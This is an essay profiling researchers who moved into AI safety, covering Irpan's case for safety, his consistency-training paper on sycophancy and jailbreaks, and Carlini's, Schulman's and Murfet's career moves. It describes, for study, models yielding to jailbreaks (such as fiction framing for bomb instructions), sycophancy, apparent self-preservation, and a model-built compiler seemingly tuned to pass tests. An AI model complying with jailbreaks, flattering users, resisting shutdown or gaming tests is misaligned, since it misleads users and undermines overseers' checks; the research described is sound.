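Alex Irpan moved into AI safety partly because he liked agents, the kind of system Bengio hopes to do without. In July 2024, after eight years on a robotics team, he began winding down his projects and joined an AI safety team within Google DeepMind. He kept the same employer, so few outsiders would have noticed the move if he hadn't explained it on his blog that August.

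Irpan sorted his reasons into three groups: personal ones, which he called boring; research interests, which he called spicier; and the "full spice" reasons for thinking that safety matters. Only the last group concerns the dangers of AI.

### Eight years of robots

Irpan had become one of the most senior people on his team and had been there longer than his manager or the previous two. He was curious whether he could learn a second field, and he thought he could risk failing. He had considered a change three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a competition whose winners write the next one. He spent all of 2022 writing it and much of 2023 recovering. The hunt partly explains the timing of his move, which might otherwise be attributed to ChatGPT.

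His second group of reasons concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Irpan preferred it to imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, because it is more general and can in principle exceed human ability. But robots still struggled to match people, so this advantage mattered little. Imitation learning was easier to debug and showed results sooner, and it had taken over much of the field. Meanwhile, researchers were applying ideas from reinforcement learning to language models, including in RLHF.

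Irpan had also always cared more about the agent than about the robot. He had stayed in robotics because success in the real world can't be faked, whereas a method can do well on an artificial benchmark and still be useless. Once language models began to act as agents on real tasks, he could work on an agent's reasoning without the hardware. He expected useful software agents to arrive before general-purpose robots in any future with both.

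Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, had argued that if robotics and language models face the same engineering problems, human-level AI should arrive with and without a body at about the same time. Google was already using software agents internally by July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar (2026) described in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* how their safety team at Google DeepMind was helping to monitor them. That fits Irpan's expectation, but these agents are well short of the human-level AI Jang was discussing.

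Irpan wrote that he was interested in how to create agents that "choose good actions" and was not calculating his expected impact. Most of reinforcement learning fits that description, so he could have pursued the interest equally well on a team trying to build a more capable agent. His first two groups of reasons explain why he left robotics, and only the third explains why he chose safety.

### The seven points

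Irpan set out his case for safety in seven steps:

1. Developers can easily train a system towards something other than what they want, because the real aim is hard to describe or to optimise.
2. A system can easily fail in situations that nobody tested or that its training data left open.
3. Developers currently deal with this by paying close attention. They inspect results, try small examples and ask how far they can trust their measurements.
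4. He doubts that this will work for superhuman systems, whose output is hard to judge, or for systems that produce millions of items a second.
5. He doubts that superhuman systems will do the right thing without better supervision than people can currently provide.
6. He expects superhuman AI in his lifetime.
7. The nearest-term outcomes depend on whether current methods get that far. He thinks the chance is low, but higher than he is comfortable with.

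The first step happens even in simple image classifiers. Developers want as many correct labels as possible, but they usually train the classifier to lower a penalty based on the probability it gives each correct label. Suppose two classifiers each choose between two labels for the same two pictures. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 both times, so it gets both right, with an average penalty of 0.67. The second gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, so it gets one wrong, but training favours it because its average penalty is only 0.40.

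The first three steps would be true even if AI never improved again. So would half of the fourth, because a system can simply produce more than people can check. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each item gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so a system producing a million items a second would need 30 million reviewers. The fifth step requires superhuman AI, the sixth is the claim that it is coming, and the seventh is the reason for urgency. A reader who rejects the sixth still has a good argument for better testing and supervision, but not Irpan's reason to fear a catastrophe.

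He defends the sixth step by pointing out that evolution works slowly, so the first species to build a modern civilisation was probably about the least intelligent one that could. That makes it likely that something could be much cleverer than people, but not that anyone will build it within a few decades. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It identifies no fundamental obstacle to superhuman AI under the current approach, and describes powerful systems by 2030 as plausible. Irpan was one of 23 core contributors, so the plan is weak evidence of his own timelines.

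He also borrowed Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI models could outdo people through sheer numbers, which reduces the need for superhuman ability. A company with enough computing power to train a model can run a vast number of copies of it. Irpan thought Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies was too high but accepted the main point.

He also believed in instrumental convergence, though he thought no current model was aware enough to develop a drive to stay switched on. Little has confirmed this part of his case. Shah and Farquhar report that their team investigated one set of apparent cases of self-preservation and found that ambiguous instructions explained them.

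Irpan also gave the opposing case, that models might keep gaining common sense and understand what people mean, while regulators catch the rare mistakes. He thought this unlikely, partly because he had changed his mind about the market. He used to believe that the best thing for alignment was to release AI products to customers where mistakes could do little damage, and let companies learn from them. ChatGPT was such a product, and companies made their models follow users' wishes. But he saw less safety research than he had hoped for, because companies solve the problems that stop them making money and can often ignore the rest.

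### An estimate of 2%

Irpan once estimated the chance that AI would "wreck everything" at around 2%. He worked through a list of questions that included how likely transformative AI was by a certain date, how likely such an AI was to develop goals, how likely it was to seek power if it had goals, and how likely it was to succeed if it sought power. He didn't publish his answers to the individual questions.

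The method is to multiply the answers. With invented numbers, suppose they are 50%, 40%, 40% and 25%:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02

Anyone answering a question has to assume that the outcomes in the earlier questions happened. Someone who gives a low figure for power-seeking because AI may never have goals counts that doubt twice.

The result is also very sensitive to the invented answers. Raising them all by ten percentage points gives about 5%, and lowering them all by ten gives about 0.5%. Nobody can judge such questions to within ten points, so 2% is best read as "small, but not tiny". The questions Irpan named also cover only one route to disaster. Bengio's formula from the year before had a separate term for people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, which doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

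Irpan wrote that he was the kind of person who thinks "2% risks of doom are worth looking at". If doom means that everyone dies, a 2% chance amounts to an average of 160 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. Irpan didn't estimate how much his own work could reduce the risk, and he seems to have concluded only that the danger was too large to dismiss. When AI Impacts asked a broadly similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%, so he evidently didn't need an unusually high estimate to change fields. It helped that he already wanted to leave robotics and liked the problems in AI safety.

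### Theory, fairness and the people around the field

Irpan had known about AI safety since the early 2010s, when much of it was mathematics. Researchers studied agents with limited computing power, Nash equilibria (outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. He enjoyed the theory but doubted it would matter, and although he was glad for somebody to try it, he didn't want to do it himself. By 2024 the field had plenty of experimental work, which suited his skills, and he thought some of it was making progress on aligning superhuman systems. Bowman and Zhong also came to alignment once it looked like work they knew how to do.

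Irpan also considered research on fairness in machine learning. He called it important, but much of it dealt with classification, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend or a borrower will repay, and involved too few agents and actions for his taste. He thought people exaggerated the hostility between fairness and safety researchers, since most of those he had met in either field were pleased when someone joined. He saw both fields as dealing with optimisation that goes wrong.

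Irpan took more care to separate AI safety research from the community around it. Much of the early writing about superintelligence came from effective altruists and from rationalists, a loose movement devoted to better reasoning, so people tend to assume that anyone who approves of the research also approves of the movements. Bowman had faced the same assumption two years earlier. Irpan had gone through an effective altruism phase from about 2015 to 2018, as a supporter rather than a member, and now felt neither much affinity nor much hatred for it. He had no account on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, though he read posts that people sent him. The distinction he drew is fair, because whether a system can learn the wrong objective doesn't depend on who first worried about it.

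### Does safety research make AI more capable?

Irpan raised what may be the most serious objection to his move, which is that safety research has often advanced capabilities instead. He gave four examples. People motivated by safety worked out the scaling laws that now guide the largest models. RLHF led to InstructGPT and then to ChatGPT. Better tests gave developers a clearer target for making models more able, without making them safer to the same degree. Representation engineering, a way of reading and changing a model's internal values, became popular with open-source developers because it made jailbreaks cheaper. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.)

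Critics who don't think safety matters see this history as companies pretending not to care about money. Others, who care a great deal about safety, complain of "safetywashing", or labeling work as safety when it does nothing to make AI safer.

Irpan replied that anyone can call anyone insincere or confused, that the accused can't disprove it at the time, and that others can judge only by what the person does afterwards. He found most people in the field either genuine or confused, rather than insincere, and thought aiming for safety while confused was better than not aiming for it at all.

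This addresses the charge of bad faith but not the harder part of the objection, which is about effects. The researchers who found the scaling laws could have been sincere and still have sped up the development of systems they feared. Aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming for it only if the confused work does no more harm than the work it replaces. For scaling laws, that depends on how soon someone else would have found them, which nobody knows.

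Irpan's own choice is easier to defend, because the alternative was further research on making robots more capable. Even if half of his safety work improved Google's models, he would probably be adding less to capabilities than before. This defence would not work for someone who came to safety from a field such as medieval history, or whose safety work gave a company's most advanced model a new ability.

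### What robotics taught him

Irpan expected some of his experience to transfer because other fields were starting to run into the problems of robotics. He argued this in *tragedies of reality*, a post from 8 July 2024. He began changing jobs that month, so he may have written it with the move in mind.

The post begins at a 2023 conference, where someone said they would move all the money from robotics to another part of machine learning because progress on robots was so slow. Irpan agreed that it was slow but thought this was because roboticists can't avoid the hard problems. Programmers dislike data that any part of a program can change at any time, because it makes errors hard to trace. The whole physical world is like that for a robot, which can observe only part of the world, and unreliably.

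Chatbots that search the web have the same problem. Bing's chatbot once insisted that the second *Avatar* film, which was already out, had not been released. People later failed to reproduce the mistake because the chatbot found news articles about it and corrected itself. Users' claims that ChatGPT had become worse reminded Irpan of sudden drops in a robot's performance, when he and his colleagues couldn't tell whether to blame the model, the surroundings or their own habit of reading too much into a few trials.

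Irpan took his best evidence from games. Some Go programs play far better than any human, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a strategy that beats them. One of them learned it and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked program. This supports the second of Irpan's seven points, that good average performance can hide a weakness that an opponent will find. His main worry was that society would become bad at deciding when a model has proven itself. He expected roboticists to be ahead on this problem, since they had complained for years about evaluation, irreproducible results and misleading demonstrations.

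Irpan describes a set of suspicions more than a technique like Grosse's curvature approximation. They are plausibly useful in safety research, but it is hard to show that any particular result depended on them, since good researchers in other fields have them too.

### Consistency training

Irpan was joint first author of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind published in October 2025. The paper is about models that respond well when asked directly but may respond badly when irrelevant text is added to the prompt. For example, a model that answers that 2 + 2 is 4 may say 5 if the user mentions liking that answer, which is sycophancy. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may explain it when asked for realistic fiction about bombs, which is a jailbreak.

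The simpler of the paper's two methods is bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, which comes from an earlier paper that Bowman co-authored. The researchers ask the model the plain question and save its answer. They then add the misleading text to the question and train the model to give the saved answer, so nobody has to write an ideal response. If the developer changes its rules on what to refuse, the team can generate new answers from a model that follows the new rules, whereas training on old examples would reinforce the old ones.

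The second method, activation consistency training or ACT, was new. It works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Training lowers the average of

‖*h*(altered prompt) − *h*₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all the model's layers and over the words that both prompts share at the end. Here *h* stands for the activations of the model in training, and *h*₀ for those of the model before training started. The aim is for the model to be in nearly the same internal state when it begins to answer, whether or not the misleading text is there.

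In a preliminary test, the team copied the activations from the plain prompt directly into a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with ACT achieved only 64%.

The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and four open models from Google's Gemma family. The table gives percentages for Gemini. The first two columns show results from training against sycophancy, and the last two show results from separate training against jailbreaks.

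| Training | Resisted a wrong suggestion | Correct on MMLU | Jailbreaks that worked (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| Answers from older models | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in one test, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. There were only 105 of these, and they resembled harmful ones, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues report that other settings gave milder protection with fewer wrong refusals, and they expect that adding examples of acceptable requests would help. Gemini had little room to improve on sycophancy, and ACT made almost no difference there. Both methods helped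 the Gemma models more. For example, either method raised the share of wrong suggestions that the largest Gemma 3 model resisted from 68% to about 80%.

The evidence for using fresh answers is mixed. Old answers did great damage in the sycophancy experiment, where they came from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. In the jailbreak experiment, they came from the previous generation of Google's own models and sometimes worked better than BCT. On the smallest Gemma 3 model, old answers cut the jailbreak success rate from 89% to 4%, while BCT cut it only to 34%.

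The team had expected ACT to be either too difficult to train or much better than BCT, because it acts on the model's internal workings, but they report that they were wrong. This is the kind of candour about evaluation that Irpan had hoped roboticists would bring. The team also tested the model on jailbreaks that were not used in its training, and checked the automatic judge by hand on deliberately difficult cases. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether the model had refused a harmless request.

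Other parts of the work fit his account less well. He had moved towards reinforcement learning and agents, but BCT trains a model to copy its own saved answers, which is closer to the imitation learning he had found less interesting. The tests use questions and answers, with no agent acting in the world. This doesn't show that he gave up on those interests, since it is one paper with five authors and companies don't publish everything their researchers do.

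Consistency training also addresses the early steps of his argument better than the later ones. It makes a model's good behaviour more reliable in unusual situations, but someone must first check that the behaviour is good. The team kept only those jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the plain request. With a superhuman system, people might not recognise a subtly wrong answer to the plain question, and the training would then teach the model to give that answer consistently.

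As for the objection about capabilities, the method gave Gemini no new abilities, and the model's MMLU score fell slightly. The method would still help Google sell Gemini, since customers want an assistant that resists manipulation. Shah and Farquhar argue for such work in their summary, although they don't mention this paper. Their team used to avoid working on Gemini's current problems because it thought they were poor guides to future risks. They now think progress on today's models has a good chance of carrying over to the models that will speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough.

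### Two years later

Irpan says little about the decision in his blog's anniversary posts from 2025 and 2026. In *ten years*, from August 2025, he reviews video games and regrets writing less. The latest, *eleven years*, is dated 18 August 2026 and written as a text adventure game in which he is the player. He notes with some dismay that most of his posts that year were about AI, and says that model misbehaviour "does not feel handled". He also describes having a conversation about how much current models help bioterrorists, then realising that he was short of oranges.

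Irpan still finds it strange that some people he knows work on making models more capable while doubting that the technology should exist. He can see why someone might want to be the person in charge, but asks whether that reasoning holds for one of thousands of ordinary engineers. Safety researchers at the same companies could ask a similar question, since each is also one employee among many and their work can make the product easier to release.

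Irpan no longer thinks dwelling on the disagreement is useful, and would rather do something about the problem than persuade others to join him. In 2024 he said that the move might not be permanent and that he would reconsider if AI progress stalled. Two years later, he saw no obvious signs of a slowdown.

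## Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman: a change of laboratory

Irpan stayed at Google DeepMind when he changed his research subject. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at the same company, left for Anthropic in March 2025 and kept working on security. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had announced his move to Anthropic seven months earlier. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, although he already led alignment research at OpenAI. Both men gave safety as one reason for changing employers, and both had worked on it before.

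### Breaking things at Google

Carlini joined Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018. On an old copy of his homepage, he says that most of his work develops attacks on machine learning systems to demonstrate their security and privacy risks. In 2018 he and two co-authors showed that most of the defences against adversarial examples at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, did not work. He later helped show that GPT-2 could reveal personal details from its training data, and that an outsider could have tampered with 0.01% of the pictures in several popular image collections. All this work counts as AI safety under the broad definition, and he did it without changing his aim.

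For years Carlini saw no danger in language models because he saw little use in them. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), he recalls a dinner OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss the implications of GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious. GPT-2 did no harm, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, since the people he argued with were worried about later models.

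He kept this view through the release of GPT-3. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he writes that in about 2021 he was sure a network trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. When models did, he looked for another limit he could believe in and didn't find one. In an August 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Carlini also said he had spent at least a few hours a week using language models over the past year and wrote code at least 50% faster as a result.

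Carlini grew more worried as his respect for the models grew, and he expressed that worry publicly before he changed jobs. In a talk that Willison quoted in September 2024, he told people working on alignment that his own field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on getting a network to label a picture correctly when somebody is trying to fool it. The field had made very little progress on defences, even though the goal was simple and anyone could find the failures. "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time," he said. He had also co-authored a 2023 paper on jailbreaks, so he was testing the results of alignment training while still at Google.

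### Permission to publish

Unlike the researchers in the earlier sections, Carlini gave a complaint about his old employer as his main reason for moving. He explained it in *Career Update* (2025), a shortened version of a document he had sent to his colleagues. Google had merged Brain into DeepMind, and he no longer believed that DeepMind's leaders supported the kind of security and privacy research he did. Getting a paper approved had become considerably harder over several years. He wrote that he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules said, though outsiders might think he had had no trouble. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and blamed only the leadership.

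Carlini based the complaint on two beliefs. He believed that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in a short time and no organisation can do it alone. He also believed that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without the gloss of a press release or the hedging of a legal brief.

The managers may have had good reasons. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, and a company may be liable for what its researchers admit. Carlini left out the details of his internal complaints, so readers can't tell whether the managers were weighing risks like these or protecting the company's image. Google DeepMind continued to publish some unflattering results, such as the jailbreak success rates in Irpan's paper on consistency training. But that paper also offered a remedy, and a company may approve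 such a paper more readily than one that only reports a flaw. The paper also doesn't show how hard it was to get approval.

Freedom to publish is partly a professional interest, since researchers build their reputations on papers. It also matters for safety if other developers' systems have the same flaws and those developers will fix them only after reading about them. Carlini could have cared about publishing for both reasons. His move shows less about his view of AI risk than it might seem to, because a researcher who thought the risk was small could have left over the same dispute.

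### The one-year plan

Carlini spent several months choosing between three options. He could join Anthropic, start a security non-profit, for which he had several potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics, or apply for a university post, which he considered only briefly. In *Career Update* he gives three reasons for choosing Anthropic, and says the first mattered most:

- He studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could influence their design before release.
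- He thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people's projects, which a professor or the head of a non-profit has to do.
- He could easily reverse the decision. If Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months at nobody else's expense, whereas he would owe a non-profit or a university two or three years.

He committed himself to one year and said he might then go independent, join a university or stay.

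Carlini expected readers to ask why someone who felt obstructed by one large company would join another. Before deciding, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers. They told him that the company keeps its methods for training better models to itself but treats safety as research and publishes it, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. That policy requires somebody to decide which results are about safety and which are about building a better model, and much of the work in the field is about both. He also admitted that he had received special assurances that another recruit might not get.

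Carlini didn't trust Anthropic completely and advised readers never to trust any company that far. In his view, a company doesn't want anything, so what matters is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard. Both can change, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, about a month before his year there was up.

Carlini's move did not rest on a belief that human-level AI was close. On 5 March 2025 he wrote that he didn't expect full artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the next two or three years, though with a large margin of error, and that he should rethink everything if it looked possible in a year's time. Eight days later, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he wrote that AGI within three years and a plateau for the next five were both possible, but that he expected something in between. He still believed that some fundamental obstacle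 would stop language models from improving exponentially, but admitted that he had no idea what it was and no evidence for it.

In the week between the two jobs, Carlini wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, which concentrated on the dangers of fraud, mass surveillance, unreliable systems in important jobs, addictive content, unemployment and the concentration of power. He argued that extinction lay on the same spectrum but had to be less likely and come later, because causing it would take a system with more intelligence and independence than causing the other harms. He concluded that people should start with the nearer risks, which are easier to believe in, and build from there.

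This is sensible advice on persuasion, but it does not show that the nearer risks matter more, since an unlikely event can still be the worst, as Irpan's estimate of 2% illustrated. It also depends on society having time to learn from the lesser harms. Carlini acknowledged that his argument fails if models become superhuman within days or weeks of becoming generally capable, or if people see the lesser harms and do nothing about them.

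### Half his time on "science fiction"

Eight months into the job, Carlini wrote in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), the written version of a keynote talk at a conference on language models, that two or three years earlier he had spent almost all his time on adversarial examples and similar problems. He now spent about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction. For example, he studied how well models can automate attacks on computer systems and how to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with biological weapons. He didn't regret the earlier research, but he said nobody he knew was troubled by the field's standard example, in which a network misclassifies a slightly altered photograph of a cat as guacamole.

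This is the clearest evidence that Carlini switched, but the switch was only partial. He still tested systems by trying to break them, though the harms he had in mind became much larger. Although he had moved to a laboratory known for alignment, he did not claim to work on the field's central problem, misalignment, in which a system consistently acts towards a harmful end that nobody gave it. He wrote that he didn't know how to do effective research on misalignment and encouraged anyone who did to try. He disagreed with most of the argument for worrying about it, but told his audience to engage with that argument instead of calling it science fiction.

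Carlini appealed to his audience's sense of responsibility. A couple of months earlier, a cryptographer had asked him why people who hadn't created the problem should give up their mathematics to work on it, and he had no great answer. Language-model researchers, he said, didn't have that excuse. By his count, about 80% of that year's conference papers were about making the models better, and 10% to 20% were related to safety. He wanted researchers who were improving the models to move to safety, and saw no point in moving people between work on present harms and work on future ones.

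He also told the audience that he would gain financially if language models succeeded, and that they should weigh his opinion with that in mind. He said he didn't know the answer to the question in his title.

### The end of the year

Carlini's year ended in March 2026. He seems to have published no account of the re-evaluation he had promised, but he stayed at Anthropic. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), a security podcast episode from 24 April, introduces him as working there, and he was still representing the company in June.

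Carlini's view of what models could do changed in the last weeks of 2025. In March he had set aside the possibility that models might find unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, because it was too obviously bad to need discussing and he wanted to show that much weaker models were dangerous too. By November he expected models to find and exploit new flaws soon. He cited CyberGym, a test with about a thousand programs that contain known flaws. The best model had found about 13% of the flaws when the test came out earlier that year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 now found 66%, given thirty attempts at each.

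Some of that rise may come from the repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 3.5% of the time has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.965³⁰) of succeeding at least once in thirty independent attempts. But Carlini considered this a fair measure of the danger, because an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

In early March 2026, Carlini told about 700 security researchers in San Francisco that he had used Anthropic's models to find serious flaws in Linux and in Ghost, a web-publishing program. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* reports that he had never found a flaw in either before, and now had many. He said that current models were "better vulnerability researchers than I am" and that the balance between attackers and defenders over the past two decades was probably ending. His reputation as the field's professional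 sceptic gave the statement weight. But success in finding security flaws is unusually easy to check. It doesn't follow that models are about to overtake people at work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, including much of alignment.

Two days after the talk, according to Hindustan Times, Carlini wrote to his colleagues that he didn't think they should release Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, yet. Four months earlier, in November, he had said that language models still felt like tools to him and that he would never restrict hammers or debugging software, but that it would be irresponsible to promise never to treat a model as a weapon. In April Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of preview partners, under a programme that Willison thought necessary. Carlini had chosen the company hoping for this kind of influence before release, although nothing published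 shows how much his note affected the decision.

By June Carlini was arguing for a release. Anthropic had brought out Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, and the US government had barred foreigners from using either, so the company shut off access for everyone. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington with a team that argued the world was better off with Fable than without it, even though nobody could guarantee its safety. The two positions are compatible, since three months had passed and Fable had protections that the March model lacked. But his earlier warning about his financial interest applies more strongly to the June position, when he was making his employer's case to a regulator, than to the March one, when he was telling his employer something inconvenient.

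One of Carlini's 2026 projects is hard to describe as safety work. In February he had several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. He published the result on the day Anthropic released the model, and Willison called it the most convincing account of what the model could do. Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, thought the compiler resembled the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and that some design choices seemed aimed at passing tests. Both customers and people worried about AI can see from such a demonstration how fast AI is advancing.

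### What PPO does

Schulman's best-known work also has two uses. In 2017 he and four colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that they tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later, the InstructGPT team, which included Schulman, used PPO for the last step of RLHF.

In that step, the reward model, already trained on people's preferences, scores each answer that the language model writes. Another network predicts the score, and the advantage, *A*, is the actual score minus the predicted one. If an answer scores 3 and the prediction was 1, *A* is 2, and training should make the model more likely to write that answer's words. If *A* is negative, training should make those words less likely.

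The difficulty is how far to go. The scores belong to answers that the model wrote before the update, so after a large change they are a poor guide to what it will write next. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each word with the old one. Calling this ratio *r*, it maximises the average of

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. Suppose *ε* is 0.2, *A* is 2 and the word had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 raises the expression from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further gains nothing. If *A* were −2, lowering the probability below 0.08 would gain nothing. Once the updates on one batch of answers are finished, the model writes new ones and the process starts again.

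Many small steps can still move a model far from where it started, and the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked. Training could therefore produce strange answers that the reward model overrated. To prevent this, the InstructGPT team subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model moved away from the version that had learned from written examples.

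*A* can come from human preferences, the score in a video game or the number of mathematics problems solved, because nothing in the formula refers to what people want. Carlini explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by giving an earlier one hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. DeepSeek used a close relative of PPO, and the result was a more capable model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* he worries that criminals could use the same kind of training to make a model better at deceiving people. The source of the reward does not by itself decide whether the work is alignment, because people prefer answers that are correct and useful, so even training on their preferences makes a better product, as ChatGPT showed.

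Zhong's and Bowman's definitions of alignment would classify such work differently, but under either one, improving PPO does not address the harder problem, because a better optimiser fits the reward model more closely even where the reward model is wrong.

### Five months at Anthropic

CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'* reports that Schulman helped lead OpenAI's post-training team, which prepared models for ChatGPT, and was also the company's head of alignment science.

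Schulman announced his departure from OpenAI in August 2024 in a note to colleagues that he also posted on X. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quotes his wish to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He thought he could gain new perspectives at Anthropic and work with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most. He added that he wasn't leaving for lack of support. According to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Says He Will Move To Anthropic*, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment.

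Schulman's word "deepen" matters because it describes more of the work he was already doing. He gave equal prominence to his wish to return to technical work, which someone who had spent years leading teams might have whatever the subject. He named no danger, gave no timeline and didn't say which alignment problems he meant to work on. His praise for OpenAI's leaders may have been sincere, but a departing co-founder also has good reason to be polite, especially when other senior people have just left. One of them, Jan Leike, had led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman systems and had also gone to Anthropic.

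In February 2025 Schulman left Anthropic as well. Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that Anthropic was sad to see him go but supported his decision to pursue new opportunities. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end* puts his stay at five months. Schulman praised his colleagues and the research environment but said only that he had chosen an "extremely compelling" alternative. Fortune (2025), citing two unnamed people, reported that he was joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company, later named Thinking Machines, had not yet announced a product or a clear direction.

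Schulman may have received a very good offer, found less at Anthropic than he had hoped for, or cared more about technical work and a new company than about alignment. His few public statements are consistent with all of these explanations. His publications can't settle the matter either, because he stayed only five months, and a project he started in the autumn might not have become a paper until long after he left. His departure doesn't show that he had lost interest in alignment, since he could have continued working on it at the start-up. The two men's stated plans were also a poor guide to how long they would stay. Schulman had called the move a new chapter of his career but was gone by February, while Carlini, who promised Anthropic only a year, was still there after fifteen months.

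## Daniel Murfet and Boaz Barak: from mathematics to alignment

Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, and Boaz Barak was a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard. Both came to alignment through the mathematics of deep learning. Murfet thinks alignment may be stuck because it lacks a theory, while Barak, who joined OpenAI, doesn't expect any single insight to solve it.

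### Lee Sedol and the scaling laws

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee told reporters he was sad to have lost but that players would learn a lot from the program. Murfet didn't believe him. In an interview from about early 2023, Murfet said he had expected people in one field after another to say the same thing while feeling their work had lost its meaning. Lee retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

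Murfet thought that he and Lee worked for similar reasons. He saw mathematics as a wall that people had been building for thousands of years. Somebody else would eventually have laid each of his bricks, but he could lay them sooner. He thought this was hardly worth a career if a machine would soon do all the work for "30 cents of electricity". Not every mathematician would feel this way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes "industrial" mathematicians, who welcome AI as a collaborator.

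AlphaGo also changed what Murfet expected of neural networks. Its network played very well even without the program's search through possible moves. He concluded that a system that perceives a problem in the right way needs little further reasoning. Even so, he expected human-level AI only by the end of the century.

Murfet then read a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, which showed that the error of several kinds of network falls predictably as they get more data. He remembers the paper as being from September 2019, but it first appeared in December 2017. If reasoning was mostly perception, and more data reliably improved perception, deep learning might reach human-level reasoning without new ideas. OpenAI's better-known scaling laws followed in January 2020. Murfet came to see such laws as a universal phenomenon because they held for different designs and over many orders of magnitude,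 and he began to think seriously about changing his research.

He was not yet worried about safety. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found it underwhelming, and most mathematicians he knew thought deep learning was a fad. By his own account, his first reaction to the scaling laws was largely selfish, a worry that his clever brain might lose its value. In a 2020 essay that shook him, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that academics judge costs by academic budgets. Training GPT-2 had cost almost nothing compared with building a chemical plant, so companies could afford to spend much more. When GPT-3 then learned new tasks from examples in its prompt, he began to believe that an AI system could pursue goals of its own.

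### From learning theory to alignment

Murfet took up singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry, to understand why deep learning worked. He compared this to studying thermodynamics in the age of steam engines. He said he noticed that he cared less about his old subjects, and that the change wasn't quite a decision.

Murfet came to alignment later. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), he recalls that Alexander Oldenziel, who was interested in alignment, wrote to ask whether the theory could help with it. Murfet missed the first email, and later answered no. He had long thought that controlling intelligent machines would be a serious problem, but not a pressing one because AI didn't work. By then he also believed that AI was going to work, and Oldenziel made him notice that this didn't fit with his view that the problem wasn't pressing.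 Conversations with a former student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, also pushed him towards the subject.

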